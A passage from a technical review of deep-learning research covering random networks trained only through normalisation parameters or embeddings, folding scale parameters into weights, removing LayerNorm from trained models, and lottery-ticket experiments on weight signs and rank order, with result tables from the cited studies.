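A smaller case shows how it works. Let the target be 3x₁ + x₂. Two frozen hidden units compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and frozen output weights multiply them by 1 and 2. Ignoring β, the output is

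γ₁(x₁ + x₂) + 2γ₂(x₁ − x₂)

which equals the target if γ₁ = 2 and γ₂ = 0.5. Setting β to 3 in both hidden units keeps their ReLUs on for all inputs of length up to 1. It adds 3 + 2 · 3 = 9 to the output, and the next β subtracts this.

A target with l layers of width d therefore needs a random network with 2l layers, half of which have d² units. With suitable skip connections, the random network can be deep instead of wide. For any whole number k from 1 to d, it then needs d/k + 1 layers of width dk for each target layer, rounding d/k up. To reproduce a target layer of width 100, which has 10,000 weights, the random network could use a hidden layer of 10,000 units or 101 layers of width 100. Either option requires between one and two million frozen weights.

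If W* has rank r, meaning that it is the product of a d × r and an r × d matrix, the random network needs only width dr instead of d². Giannou and colleagues also show that most of the random weights can be zero. If each weight is non-zero with probability about √(log d / d), the construction still works with probability at least 1 − 1/d.

The theorem's construction uses one γ for every weight it reproduces, so it replaces d² matrix entries with d² scale parameters and does not reduce the number of learned parameters. ResNet-866 has about 32,000 γ values, so by this count they could reproduce at most a small network. This is consistent with the finding that small, fully trained ResNets do somewhat better, although the theorem is about fully connected networks and the comparison is rough.

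The construction doesn't explain how the BatchNorm-only networks work. It keeps every ReLU on, and its deep version needs every γ to be non-zero, whereas the trained networks switched off a quarter or more of their features. It also treats BatchNorm's means and variances as constants. Giannou and colleagues caution that gradient descent may not find the solutions they construct.

### Training only a transformer's embeddings

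In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) trained only a transformer's token embeddings, position embeddings (a vector for each place in the text) and output layer. They froze everything in between, leaving the normalisation parameters γ at 1 and β at 0. Their main models had two layers, a width of 1,024 and about 25 million frozen parameters. They trained between 90,000 and 630,000 parameters, depending on the task.

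They tested the models on adding two numbers modulo 199, finding the value paired with a given key in a list of up to 30 pairs, adding two ten-digit numbers, and deciding whether a string of parentheses balances. The table gives median accuracy over ten runs, in per cent.

| Task | Embeddings and output only, width 1,024 | Embeddings and output only, width 16 | Everything, width 1,024 | Everything, width 16 |
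|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100.0 | 1.3 | 100.0 | 97.2 |
| Finding a value | 100.0 | 7.5 | 100.0 | 12.0 |
| Ten-digit addition | 100.0 | 26.6 | 100.0 | 67.5 |
| Parentheses | 100.0 | 87.3 | 92.3 | 100.0 |

The wide random models solved all four tasks. The effect of width is clearest in modular addition, which a fully trained model of width 16 can nearly solve, while a random model of the same width does little better than chance. The parentheses result is weaker evidence, because training only the output layer of the wide model gave 92.3% accuracy.

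Each of the three trained parts was necessary for at least one task. With only the output layer trained, accuracy did not come close to 100% on any task. With the output layer frozen and the embeddings trained, accuracy on modular addition reached 68.3% on the training examples but 1.2% on new ones. With the position embeddings frozen, accuracy on ten-digit addition fell to 48.5%.

Zhong and Andreas attribute the successes to what they call subspace selection. Training arranges the embeddings so that the hidden vectors vary mostly along a few directions, in which the random layers already compute something useful. In the random model for modular addition, ten directions accounted for 72.9% of the variation in the 1,024-dimensional embeddings, compared with 42.0% in the fully trained model. The ten most variable individual features accounted for only 2.8%, so the embeddings select directions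 that mix many features, whereas γ can only act on one feature at a time. But in the first layer of the models for finding a value, ten directions accounted for less of the variation in the random model (30.0%) than in the trained one (83.5%).

If this explanation is right, random transformers should perform poorly on computations that need many directions at once. Zhong and Andreas tested this by training random transformers to imitate other transformers of different widths. The error rose sharply as the width of the imitated model increased from 12 to 32.

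Random transformers are also bad at memorising. A fully trained model of width 128 learned 80.5% of 262,144 random associations, while a random one learned 4.5%. The random model had fewer trainable parameters and also stored less in each, 0.41 bits compared with 2.88 in the fully trained model.

On simple children's stories, a random model of width 512 had a loss of 2.64, compared with 1.35 for a fully trained one, so its perplexity was about 3.6 times as high. A fully trained model of width 32 does about as well as the random model, with less than a tenth as many trainable parameters. The random model's stories were mostly grammatical but made little sense.

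*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that a transformer whose weights are all random can reproduce a kernel estimator when given a suitable prompt. A kernel estimator is a standard formula that predicts a value by averaging known examples, giving more weight to the nearer ones. No weights are trained, so everything specific to the task comes from the prompt.

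### Random attention weights and random attention patterns

Freezing all the inner layers doesn't show which of them needs to learn. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, froze one component at a time and trained the rest, using three variants of a current transformer design:

- Frozen-QK keeps the query and key weights at their random starting values.
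- Frozen-MLP does the same with the MLP weights.
- MixiT has no queries or keys. Each attention head mixes positions in fixed random proportions that are the same for every input.

The table compares two of these variants with a fully trained model. In the multi-step lookup task, the model repeatedly moves from the current token to the token that followed its most recent earlier occurrence.

| Task | Measure | Everything trained | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
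|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a value | accuracy (%) | 100 | 97.01 | 11.24 |
| Multi-step lookup | accuracy (%) | 99.99 | 96.73 | 48.58 |
| Ten-digit addition | accuracy (%) | 98.58 | 100 | 100 |
| Modular addition | accuracy (%) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Parentheses | accuracy (%) | 95.80 | 97.38 | 96.17 |
| Yelp reviews, positive or negative | accuracy (%) | 90.55 | 90.86 | 92.56 |
| Wikipedia text | loss | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |
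| Educational web text | loss | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.08 |

MixiT does well when the task requires information from the same positions every time, as in adding numbers of a fixed length, or when a rough summary of all the words is enough, as with reviews. It fails when it has to search the text for a particular token, because the right position depends on the content. The same limitation hurts it on ordinary text, where its perplexity is 2.6 to 2.8 times that of the fully trained model.

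Frozen-QK can search, and Dong and colleagues found induction heads in it. The match between tokens i and j depends on

(W_Q h_i) · (W_K h_j)

where W_Q and W_K are the frozen query and key matrices and h_i and h_j are the tokens' current vectors. The embeddings, value weights and MLPs that produce those vectors all train. They can learn to put information in directions where the random matrices happen to produce the right match. So the attention weights in Frozen-QK are random, but the attention pattern is learned.

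Dong and colleagues call its results on ordinary text surprisingly close to those of the standard model. That description fits web text, where its loss is 0.11 higher, equivalent to 12% higher perplexity. On Wikipedia text its loss is 0.29 higher, equivalent to 34% higher perplexity, which is a substantial difference.

They also prove that one layer of attention and MLP with random queries and keys can approximate any continuous function whose output at each position depends only on the text up to that point. Like the theorem about γ, this result doesn't show whether training finds the solution. They attribute MixiT's failures to its attention step being linear, since looking up a token is not a linear operation. That argument covers only the attention step, and MixiT's trained MLPs are non-linear, so the evidence that the whole model fails comes from the experiments.

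Frozen-QK shows that a model can learn to search without learning query and key weights. A normally trained model may still need the ones it learned. Peng and colleagues' small transformer, for example, lost both its abilities without them.

For memorisation, the MLPs mattered more. Dong and colleagues trained two-layer models on 262,144 random associations, the same number that Zhong and Andreas used.

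| Model | Trainable parameters | Associations learned (%) | Bits per trainable parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything trained | 790,400 | 100 | 2.98 |
| Frozen-QK | 724,352 | 69 | 2.25 |
| MixiT | 724,736 | 67 | 2.18 |
| Frozen-MLP | 394,880 | 19 | 1.13 |

Freezing the MLPs reduces the number of stored associations the most, partly because it halves the number of trainable parameters, but each remaining trainable parameter also stores less. Freezing the queries and keys removes only 8% of the trainable parameters, yet the model stores 31% fewer associations. Dong and colleagues conclude that attention and MLPs work together to store associations. The true gap between the partly frozen and fully trained models may be larger, since the fully trained model learned every association and might have had room for more.

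### Depth and the choice of frozen weights

Extra layers helped the BatchNorm-only ResNets but not the random transformers. When Dong and colleagues trained only the embeddings and output layer, a two-layer model solved ten-digit addition perfectly, while models with 8 and 16 layers scored about 23%. In models trained on Wikipedia text, the vectors for different tokens became more alike as depth increased, with their average covariance rising from 0.002 with two layers to 0.054 with 32. The output layer can't distinguish between tokens if their vectors are nearly the same by the last layer.

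MixiT solved the addition task at all three depths. Dong and colleagues designed its random mixing to keep the tokens distinct by adding only a small random change to each token's own vector. But its MLPs and value weights also train, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the mixing design. Something similar may explain the ResNet results, where BatchNorm restores the scale of each feature and γ and β can adjust every layer. In a random transformer, the signal must pass through all the layers before it reaches another trained parameter.

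Frozen layers can also come from a pretrained model. In *Borrowed Geometry*, Bektursun (2026) placed trainable input and output layers around either six frozen layers of the language model Gemma 4 31B or six frozen random layers of the same width. The tasks used strings of bits, and guessing gives an error rate of 0.5.

| Task | Frozen Gemma layers, error rate | Frozen random layers, error rate in two runs |
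|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.181 | 0.283 and 0.308 |
| Addition | 0.209 | 0.380 and 0.379 |
| Rule 90 (a cellular automaton) | 0.252 | 0.474 and 0.493 |

These differences are large and consistent, though they come from a few runs each and use the best checkpoint of each run. The evidence from a simulated robot task is weaker. Runs with one frozen Gemma layer succeeded in 60% of attempts on average, compared with about 1% for runs with a random layer, but one of the three Gemma runs collapsed to 0%. The random layer also lacked the usual scaling of attention scores, although a corrected version also failed in the single run that tested it.

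The pretrained weights therefore contributed something that random weights of similar size did not. The comparison can't show that random layers are incapable of these tasks, because six layers may be too deep for a random transformer. Zhong and Andreas had solved a different form of addition with a two-layer random transformer.

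## What scale parameters do in a fully trained network

When only γ and β are trained, γ has to select among random features. In a fully trained language model, γ usually comes right before a trained weight matrix that could do all of γ's rescaling itself, so it is hard to say what it would mean for performance to reside in γ.

### Merging γ into the next matrix

If x is the normalised vector and W is the next weight matrix, then

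W(γ ⊙ x) = (W diag(γ))x

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors feature by feature, and diag(γ) is the matrix with γ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The right-hand side multiplies each column of W by the matching entry of γ. Researchers call this absorbing or folding γ into W.

Suppose γ = (2, 0.5) and W has rows (1, 4) and (3, 2). Absorbing γ into W doubles the first column and halves the second, which gives [[2, 2], [6, 1]] with γ = (1, 1). Both versions compute the same output for every input, such as (4, 7) for x = (1, 1). Resetting γ to its starting value of 1 changes the first network's output for this x to (5, 5) but leaves the second's at (4, 7).

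The reset seems to show that γ matters in one network but not in the other, although both compute the same function. Other parameter values can make γ look far more important than it did at first. With γ = (200, 0.05) and W = [[0.01, 40], [0.03, 20]], the function is still the same, but resetting γ changes the output for (1, 1) to (40.01, 20.03). Parameter changes that leave the function unchanged are called reparameterisations.

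Where γ can be absorbed into W, the claim that "performance resides in γ" describes only how one training run divided each column's scale between γ and W, not the function the network computes. Resetting γ divides each column of the combined matrix W diag(γ) by its γ. If the model then fails, it needed those column scales, but they could have been stored in W instead. Keeping γ and resetting W has the same weakness, because after absorption γ is 1 everywhere and keeping it preserves nothing learned. Resetting the combined matrix to its initial value avoids the problem, since the result doesn't depend on how the scale was split.

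The split between W and γ can depend on details of training that have little to do with the task. Wang and colleagues analyse a simple linear model with noisy gradients and prove that if weight decay acts on W but not on γ, W stays bounded while the expected size of γ grows without limit. The code for OLMo, nanoGPT and Qwen differs in whether it applies weight decay to γ. Resetting γ could therefore have quite different effects on two models that compute much the same function.

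In *Learnable Multipliers*, Velikanov, Chahed and colleagues (2026) attached extra learned scale factors to the queries and keys of a language model. Attention depends only on the product of the two factors. During training, this product stayed stable while their ratio drifted a long way.

### Where absorption fails

γ can be absorbed only into a linear map that directly follows it. Wang and colleagues point out two places in recent models, such as Gemma 3, where no linear map directly follows γ.

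When attention normalises its queries and keys, the queries' scale parameter γ is applied after the query matrix W_Q, just before the queries are compared with the keys. Multiplying this γ by ten makes every attention score ten times larger, so attention concentrates on fewer tokens, whereas multiplying W_Q by ten has no effect because the normalisation cancels it. Together, the γ of the queries and the γ of the keys control the scale of the attention scores, which the query and key matrices can't. Resetting only one γ is still partly arbitrary, because multiplying one by a factor and dividing the other by the same factor leaves the scores unchanged.

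When a block's output is normalised before being added to the residual stream, as in x + γ ⊙ Norm(F(x)), the normalisation gives the output a standard size whatever F computes. The scale parameter γ then determines how much the block adds to the stream. Resetting γ would remove learned scaling that the block's own matrices cannot reproduce.

Wang and colleagues tested the distinction by training a Gemma-style model with 0.5 billion parameters. Weight decay on γ lowered the final loss where a matrix W follows γ, and raised it where none does. One would expect this if W can compensate for a shrinking γ and nothing can when W is absent.

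Older designs such as BERT normalise the sum of a block's input and output, then send the rescaled result both into the next matrices and along the next skip connection. Absorbing γ into the matrices would therefore leave the skip connection with the wrong values. In a trained network with BatchNorm, the stored mean and variance are fixed, so the normalisation layer is linear and can be merged into the convolution before it. In many image networks, too, the scale can therefore be in either the normalisation layer or the neighbouring weights.

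### Training with and without scale parameters

A pre-norm model may train less well without γ, even if it can compute the same functions. Wang and colleagues trained a Llama-style model with 0.12 billion parameters with and without γ. At the same peak learning rate, the model without γ ended with a loss 0.028 higher, equivalent to 2.8% higher perplexity. After they tuned the learning rate separately for this model, the difference in loss fell to 0.015.

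Wang and colleagues estimate that, at the shared learning rate, scale parameters (γ) reduce the training text needed by a factor of 1.4. That is a large benefit from so few parameters, but it is too small to support their claim that scale parameters are indispensable in practice.

Their explanation is that γ changes the path of training. Take a model with one weight, whose normalised input is multiplied by γw and whose target is a multiplier of 0.9375. As usual, γ starts at 1, and w starts at 0. Under gradient descent with very small steps,

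rate of change of γw = (γ² + w²) · (0.9375 − γw)

Without γ, the rate is just the remaining error, 0.9375 − w. The factor γ² + w² therefore measures how much γ speeds up learning. It starts at 1 and grows, because gradient descent keeps γ² − w² at exactly 1, so γ has to grow along with w. At the end w = 0.75 and γ = 1.25, and the factor is 2.125. Wang and colleagues call this self-amplifying preconditioning. (Preconditioning means reshaping the gradient steps so that training moves faster in some directions.)

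In a full matrix, the same thing happens in each column j, where γ_j² − ‖w_j‖² stays at 1. Columns that need large weights get the largest speed-up. Wang and colleagues prove that, from this starting point, the model with γ has a lower loss than the model without it at every moment after training begins.

The one-weight model also shows that a trained network can depend on a γ that the task never required. Resetting γ to 1 changes the multiplier from 0.9375 to 0.75, an error of 20%, but the model without γ also reaches 0.9375, only later. Since γ always equals √(1 + w²), it holds no information that w doesn't.

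Whether this mechanism explains the result in the language model is less clear. The proof covers a linear model under plain gradient descent, while the experiment used AdamW, which already rescales each parameter's gradient. The model without γ also did best at a peak learning rate of 0.002, half that of the model with γ, when it should have done best at a higher rate if γ's only benefit were larger effective steps.

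Velikanov and colleagues offer a different explanation. Noise in the gradients makes a weight matrix grow, weight decay shrinks it, and its size settles where the two balance, in proportion to √(learning rate / weight decay). The training settings therefore determine the size of the matrix, even if a different size would fit the data better. A scale parameter can learn the size that fits the data because its gradient is a sum over a whole column of weights, which averages out much of the noise.

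One experiment varied the balance point of a model's output matrix while keeping the relative speed of learning constant. With the last γ frozen at 1, the loss was clearly worse at extreme settings. The loss stayed stable when γ was learned, and also when a single learned number for all features replaced γ. In this experiment, the benefit therefore came from adjusting the overall scale, not from treating features differently. A simulation also fed AdamW pure random noise in place of gradients. The size of the simulated matrix closely followed that of the real one, while the learned γ behaved nothing like its simulated counterpart. However, training did pull the real matrix away from its balance point when γ was frozen and the balance point was very low.

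The two explanations differ about long training runs. In the linear model of Wang and colleagues, γ only helps training reach the same solution sooner. If Velikanov and colleagues are right, a model without enough learned scales reaches a worse solution. When they added learned factors to the rows and columns of many more matrices, the advantage in loss kept growing while the learning rate was constant, which fits their explanation. The advantage shrank slightly when the learning rate fell at the end, which also fits, because the matrices' own scales can adjust more freely when there is less noise. Both mechanisms could operate in the same model.

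After 200 billion tokens of training with the Adam optimiser, a 0.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.0% on seven benchmarks with the extra factors and 30.8% without them. With Muon, a newer optimiser, the factors raised the average from 31.9% to 33.0%. All of them can merge into the matrices before the model is used. Some were redundant even during training, because other learned factors could do the same rescaling, but the final model got worse when Velikanov and colleagues removed them.

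Wang and colleagues also improved on the standard γ. They gave queries, keys and values a separate γ each, put a second γ after each matrix, and learned the overall size of γ separately from its direction. Together with extra normalisation and selective weight decay, these changes lowered the loss of the 0.12-billion-parameter model by 0.033. Adding about the same number of ordinary MLP parameters brought only a marginal gain. But the extra normalisation changes what the model can compute, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to reparameterisation.

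### Outlier scale parameters in BERT

In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) changed γ after training in BERT and related models. Most evidence at the time suggested that such models tolerated the removal of many weights. The researchers searched the last LayerNorm in each layer for features whose γ and β were both at least three standard deviations from the average, in the same position in at least half the layers. (They relaxed these thresholds for two of the models.) BERT-base has two such features out of 768, numbers 308 and 381. They then set γ and β to zero at those positions in every layer.

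| Model | Numbers set to zero | Loss, intact | Loss, random features zeroed | Loss, outlier features zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 48 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 4.53 |
| BERT-large | 144 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 5.49 |
| Multilingual BERT | 72 | 1.93 | 1.96 | 6.92 |
| RoBERTa | 48 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 7.85 |

Zeroing the 48 numbers in BERT-base models already fine-tuned for particular tasks lowered scores by 27.9 points on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and by 44.1 points on a test of sentence similarity. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues replicated the effect in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, with a drop of nearly 30% on MNLI.

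These numbers are striking, but the experiment removed more than a learned rescaling. In BERT, all later layers receive the LayerNorm output, even through the skip connections. Setting both γ and β to zero therefore removes the feature itself from that output, layer after layer. Setting γ to 1 would have tested the rescaling, but Kovaleva and colleagues didn't try it.

The size of the γ values alone doesn't explain the damage. Zeroing the 24 largest γ values in BERT-base, wherever they were, together with the matching β, raised the loss only to 2.74. Zeroing the outlier features in the last layer alone also did no serious harm. Zeroing them in more layers did more damage, which suggests that the model relies on these features throughout its layers.

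The function of these features is only partly known. Puccetti and colleagues found that their values correlate with how often a token occurred in the pretraining data, and that they help attention heads focus on BERT's special marker tokens. Super experts play a similar role in supporting attention sinks. The parallel with super weights extends to GPT-2. GPT-2 is a pre-norm model, so Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed the MLP weights that write to a feature of the residual stream. Doing this for one feature raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, but doing it for six together increased perplexity more than 300-fold. Performance is therefore sensitive to changes in certain features of the residual stream, regardless of which parameters write to them.

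Retraining repaired most of the damage, as it did after many of the resets in earlier experiments. When Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed the same 48 numbers before fine-tuning BERT-base, the model scored only 0.7 to 2.9 points below the intact model, depending on the task.

### Resetting γ during a conversion

Yang, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Preserving LLM Architecture Standardization*, come closer to a true reset of γ in a large language model. Their aim was practical. They wanted to convert Orion-14B, which uses LayerNorm, to the Llama format, which uses RMSNorm. They dropped β, copied all the other weights and tried several starting values for the new γ.

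The KL divergence measures how far the converted model's next-token probabilities are from the original's, and is 0 if the two agree completely. Before any training, it was 3.70 with γ copied from the original, 11.53 with γ set to 1, and 39.8 with random γ. All the weights were then trained for 1,000 steps to imitate the original.

| Model | KL divergence after training | Average on six benchmarks (%) | Conversation score (1 to 10) |
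|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 58.93 | 7.49 |
| Converted, γ copied | 0.058 | 56.85 | 6.93 |
| Converted, γ set to 1 | 7.242 | 29.07 | 1.00 |

With γ set to 1, the model was still unusable because its matrices had been trained on inputs rescaled by the original γ. Every γ in this model comes right before a matrix, so if Yang and colleagues had first multiplied the old γ into those matrices, a γ of 1 would have worked exactly as well as the copied one.

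It doesn't show that a lost γ is hard to relearn either. The learning rate was 0.00001, and Adam-type optimisers move each parameter by roughly the learning rate per step, or about 0.01 at most over 1,000 steps. A γ that was reset to 1 didn't have time to return to its trained value if that value was far from 1.

In a shorter test, Yang and colleagues froze everything except γ and trained for 100 steps. Starting from the copied values, the divergence fell from 4.03 to 0.27. (The starting divergence is slightly higher than before because they measured it on a smaller sample of text.) Starting from random values, it fell only from 38.72 to 35.28. The copied γ was a good starting point, and adjusting about 415,000 of the model's 14 billion parameters compensated for most of the effect of removing β. Unlike in BatchNorm-only training, the features were already right and needed only a small correction.

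### Removing the normalisation itself

A model without γ still divides by the standard deviation σ, and this division can't be merged into a weight matrix because σ is different for every token. Some researchers have now removed the division from trained models, often keeping γ.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, replaced σ in GPT-2 with a constant, the average standard deviation over many tokens:

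y = γ · (x − μ) / σ_avg + β

This formula is linear. If σ_avg is 5, a token with σ = 4 comes out at 0.8 times its usual size, and a token with σ = 6 at 1.2 times. Changes of this size do little harm for most tokens, but the vector of the first token in a text is often almost ten times as long as the others, so it would come out far too large.

Replacing every normalisation at once damaged the model irreparably. Baroni and colleagues therefore replaced one at a time and fine-tuned the model for a while before replacing the next. They started with the normalisations before the MLPs, then replaced those for the queries and keys, then those for the values, and finally the one before the output layer. An extra term in the loss encouraged all tokens to have a similar σ. The process took 300 fine-tuning steps for the smallest GPT-2 and 800 for the largest, GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

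The resulting models had a loss 0.014 to 0.067 higher than models fine-tuned for just as long with LayerNorm in place, and more fine-tuning didn't close the gap. Baroni and colleagues conclude that LayerNorm can't play a substantial role in language modelling. This is fair if it means that a GPT-2-sized model can learn to do without LayerNorm, but the original models did need it, since they collapsed when it was removed suddenly. On a broader collection of texts, the converted GPT-2 XL had a median loss close to the original's (1.09 compared with 1.01), but its average loss was 130 because of a handful of sequences on which it made confident but wrong predictions.

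In GPT-2 Medium, the first token's vector normally grows to a length of about 3,600, but without LayerNorm it stayed between 300 and 500. Attention sinks usually accompany such an oversized vector, but they mostly remained without it. The share of attention heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention fell only from 55% to 45%.

The converted models were also overconfident, possibly in part because certain neurons in the last MLP, known as confidence neurons, stopped working. These neurons have large weights but affect all possible next tokens almost equally, so their direct effect on the prediction is small. They can still make the prediction less certain by lengthening the whole vector, because LayerNorm then shrinks everything else in it. Replacing σ with a constant removes this indirect effect. Baroni and colleagues replaced the output of the three strongest confidence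 neurons with its average, which raised the loss of the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect on the converted one.

Removing LayerNorm was meant to make models easier to analyse. Direct logit attribution, a common method, estimates how much each attention head contributes to the score of the next token. It treats LayerNorm's σ as fixed, although removing a head would change it. In the original GPT-2 Small, the estimates were off by about 49% of the true effect on average. In the converted model, the error was exactly zero because σ really is fixed.

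Attribution patching uses gradients to predict the effect of replacing an activation with its value from another prompt. On 480 prompts, its predictions were about as inaccurate without LayerNorm as with it. Many researchers had blamed LayerNorm for the method's errors, but this result means that other non-linear parts of the model must cause most of the error.

Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, fade out many normalisations together. For RMSNorm, each layer computes

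g · (h / r) ⊙ γ + (1 − g) · c · h ⊙ γ′

where h is the incoming vector, r its root mean square and c a constant chosen so that the two halves match as well as possible at the start. γ′ begins as a copy of γ and then trains separately. During training, g falls smoothly from 1 to 0. At 0, only a fixed rescaling of h remains, and it can merge into the next matrix.

Kanavalau and colleagues found that the last normalisation has a distinct function, which is to prevent the model from enlarging all its token scores by lengthening its final vector. Language models are trained to make the right token more probable, and once that token has the highest score, enlarging all the scores raises its probability further. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 88%, and doubling the scores raises this to 98%. Without the last normalisation, the scores grew rapidly during training,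 until the researchers added a penalty for vectors that strayed from a fixed length.

The table gives the loss of the GPT-2 models on the kind of web text used for fine-tuning.

| GPT-2 version | LayerNorm kept | All removed (Baroni and colleagues) | All but the last removed (Kanavalau and colleagues) | All removed (Kanavalau and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.058 | 3.069 |
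| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.755 | 2.772 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.628 | 2.623 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.514 | 2.531 |

Neither method is consistently better on this text. On the broader collection where the earlier GPT-2 XL had an average loss of 130, the new versions had losses of 2.53 with the last normalisation and 2.65 without it. The model that kept LayerNorm had a loss of 2.47. The fixed target length may have prevented the extreme errors, but the two procedures differ in several other ways.

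Kanavalau and colleagues also faded out normalisation while training small models from scratch on children's stories. When they kept the last normalisation, the loss was 0.7% to 1.5% higher than usual. The largest model had only 30 million parameters, and nobody has yet shown that the method works at the sizes people use today. After merging, the model generated text up to 1.18 times as fast.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) applies the idea to a GPT-2-sized model with a modified attention function, in order to prove facts about the model mathematically. Fine-tuning replaced all 25 normalisations with fixed linear maps and raised the loss by 0.009. The true increase is probably larger, because the comparison model didn't get the extra 1.3 billion tokens of training. A model trained from the start with a substitute for LayerNorm had a loss 0.112 higher than the converted model's,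 so removing normalisation did less harm after training than before it. The last step merged every fixed map into the matrix that follows it, so the finished model has no separate γ to reset, although its weights still contain everything learned in γ.

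## Signs, order and statistics of weights against their exact values

Merging γ into the next matrix changes almost every weight in that matrix but does not change the function the network computes. A weight's exact value therefore means little by itself. In several studies, researchers kept one property of the trained weights, such as their signs or their order, and destroyed the rest. The table shows what each edit could do to a neuron with the trained weights (0.9, −0.2, 0.5, −0.6) and the initial weights (0.3, 0.1, −0.2, −0.4).

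| Property kept | Edit | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Which weights are large (the mask) | Set the small weights to zero and the others to their initial values | (0.3, 0, 0, −0.4) |
| Sign | Give every weight a new size | (0.1, −0.7, 0.3, −0.4) |
| Rank | Use new values in the same order | (0.8, 0.1, 0.2, −0.5) |
| The set of values, but not their positions | Shuffle the weights | (−0.6, 0.5, 0.9, −0.2) |
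| Mean and variance | Draw new weights from a matching distribution | (−0.5, 0.3, 0.9, −0.1) |

Some researchers test the edited network immediately. Others train it first, so their results may show only that the property they kept is a good starting point for training.

### Masks and signs in lottery tickets

In 2019, Frankle and Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains a much smaller one that could have reached the same accuracy if trained alone. They looked for such "winning tickets" in four steps:

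1. Train the network.
2. Set the smallest weights to zero. This is called pruning.
3. Return the remaining weights to their initial values.
4. Train again with the zeros frozen, and repeat the process to remove more weights.

The small networks trained well from their original initial values but poorly from new random ones. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) investigated why, using one small network for MNIST and three for CIFAR-10. They replaced the initial values of the remaining weights with new draws, with a shuffled version of the old values, or with a constant size. All three replacements worked less well than the original values. They worked better when each weight kept its initial sign, and the constant then did as well as the original values.

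Freezing the pruned weights at their initial values usually gave worse results than freezing them at zero. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training had mostly been moving these weights towards zero, so pruning them has some of the same effect as training. To test this, they zeroed only the pruned weights that had moved towards zero and froze the others at their initial values. This worked about as well as zeroing all the pruned weights when they pruned few, and better when they pruned many.

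If pruning itself contributes to learned performance, a mask should improve an untrained network. A mask that kept the weights with the largest values after training, applied to the network's initial weights, raised accuracy on MNIST from about 10% to nearly 40%. A mask that also required each weight's sign to be unchanged by training gave about 80% on MNIST and 24% on CIFAR-10. Replacing each kept weight with a constant of the same sign raised these figures to 86% and 41%, compared with 97.7% and 78.3% after full training. The weights were not trained after these edits, so the mask and signs alone carry part of the learned performance.

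Zhou and colleagues also used gradient descent to learn a mask while the weights kept their initial signs and a constant size. With some rescaling, the masked networks reached 98.0% and 76.5%. But learning a mask is itself a form of training, with one yes-or-no choice per weight.

### New sizes for the weights of a pruned network

The original lottery-ticket procedure fails for ResNets on ImageNet. In *Find a Winning Sign*, Oh, Baik and Lee (2025) started from a later method called learning rate rewinding, which also trains and prunes in rounds but never resets the remaining weights to their initial values. They kept the final mask and signs, gave every remaining weight a new random size, and trained the network again in full, which took another 120 epochs for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

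In the first tests by Oh and colleagues, on CIFAR-100, the result depended on the normalisation layers. When they also reset the scale parameters γ and shift parameters β to their starting values, adding the signs to the mask brought no benefit. When they kept the trained γ and β, the network became about as accurate as the network that supplied the signs. They think this dependence explains why Frankle, Schwab and Morcos found in 2020 that a mask and signs worked less well without the sizes of the trained weights.

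The signs of γ and β contain little information. γ is nearly always positive after training, and resetting β to 0 removes its sign. Starting β at 0.1 with its trained sign didn't help. The sizes of these parameters must therefore matter. This may be because normalisation cancels the overall size of the incoming weights, so giving those weights new random sizes can't disturb a channel's scale if γ keeps its trained value.

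Oh and colleagues then changed the pruning rounds so that the network would not come to rely on particular values of γ and β. If ψ stands for these parameters, each pass through the network uses

α · ψ + (1 − α) · ψ_init

with a new random α between 0 and 1. The network thus has to work with everything from its initial to its current normalisation parameters. They call this method AWS, for "A Winning Sign". The table gives accuracy on ImageNet in per cent. In the "signs" columns, all the sizes were new and γ and β started from their usual initial values.

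| Network | Weights kept | Full network | Rewinding, trained weights | Rewinding, signs | AWS, trained weights | AWS, signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 27% | 75.26 | 75.11 | 73.20 | 74.48 | 74.65 |
| ResNet-50 | 14% | 75.26 | 74.58 | 71.94 | 73.63 | 73.65 |
| MobileNetV2 | 21% | 69.42 | 67.76 | 64.03 | 66.17 | 66.02 |
| MLP-Mixer | 11% | 59.57 | 58.61 | 56.91 | 58.77 | 58.62 |

With AWS, starting from the signs matched starting from the trained weights to within 0.2 points. This also held for MLP-Mixer, which uses LayerNorm instead of BatchNorm. VGG11 on CIFAR-100 needed no special treatment, because the signs from ordinary learning rate rewinding already worked well.

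The comparison doesn't separate the contribution of the signs from that of the mask. Oh and colleagues tested a mask without signs for learning rate rewinding, but they don't list one for AWS. A good mask may account for much of the result.

The mask and signs seem to influence which solution training finds. Oh and colleagues measured the error along a straight line between the weights of the AWS network and those of the network retrained from its signs. The error stayed fairly low throughout, whereas the same test with learning rate rewinding showed a high barrier. The retrained network had therefore ended up in the same low-error region, despite starting from weights of different magnitudes.

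### Rank order in language models

Aizpurua, Singh and Orús (2026), in *Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models*, edited trained language models and tested them without retraining. They first sorted the weights of each attention and MLP matrix into K clusters of similar values, with K between 16 and 64, and replaced every weight with the mean of its cluster:

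Ŵ[d, o] = c_L[d, o]

Grouping the weights into clusters and replacing each weight with its cluster's mean raised the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only from 8.64 to 9.08, although a matrix with 58 million weights may have just 32 different values left. Most of the detail in the exact values is therefore unnecessary.

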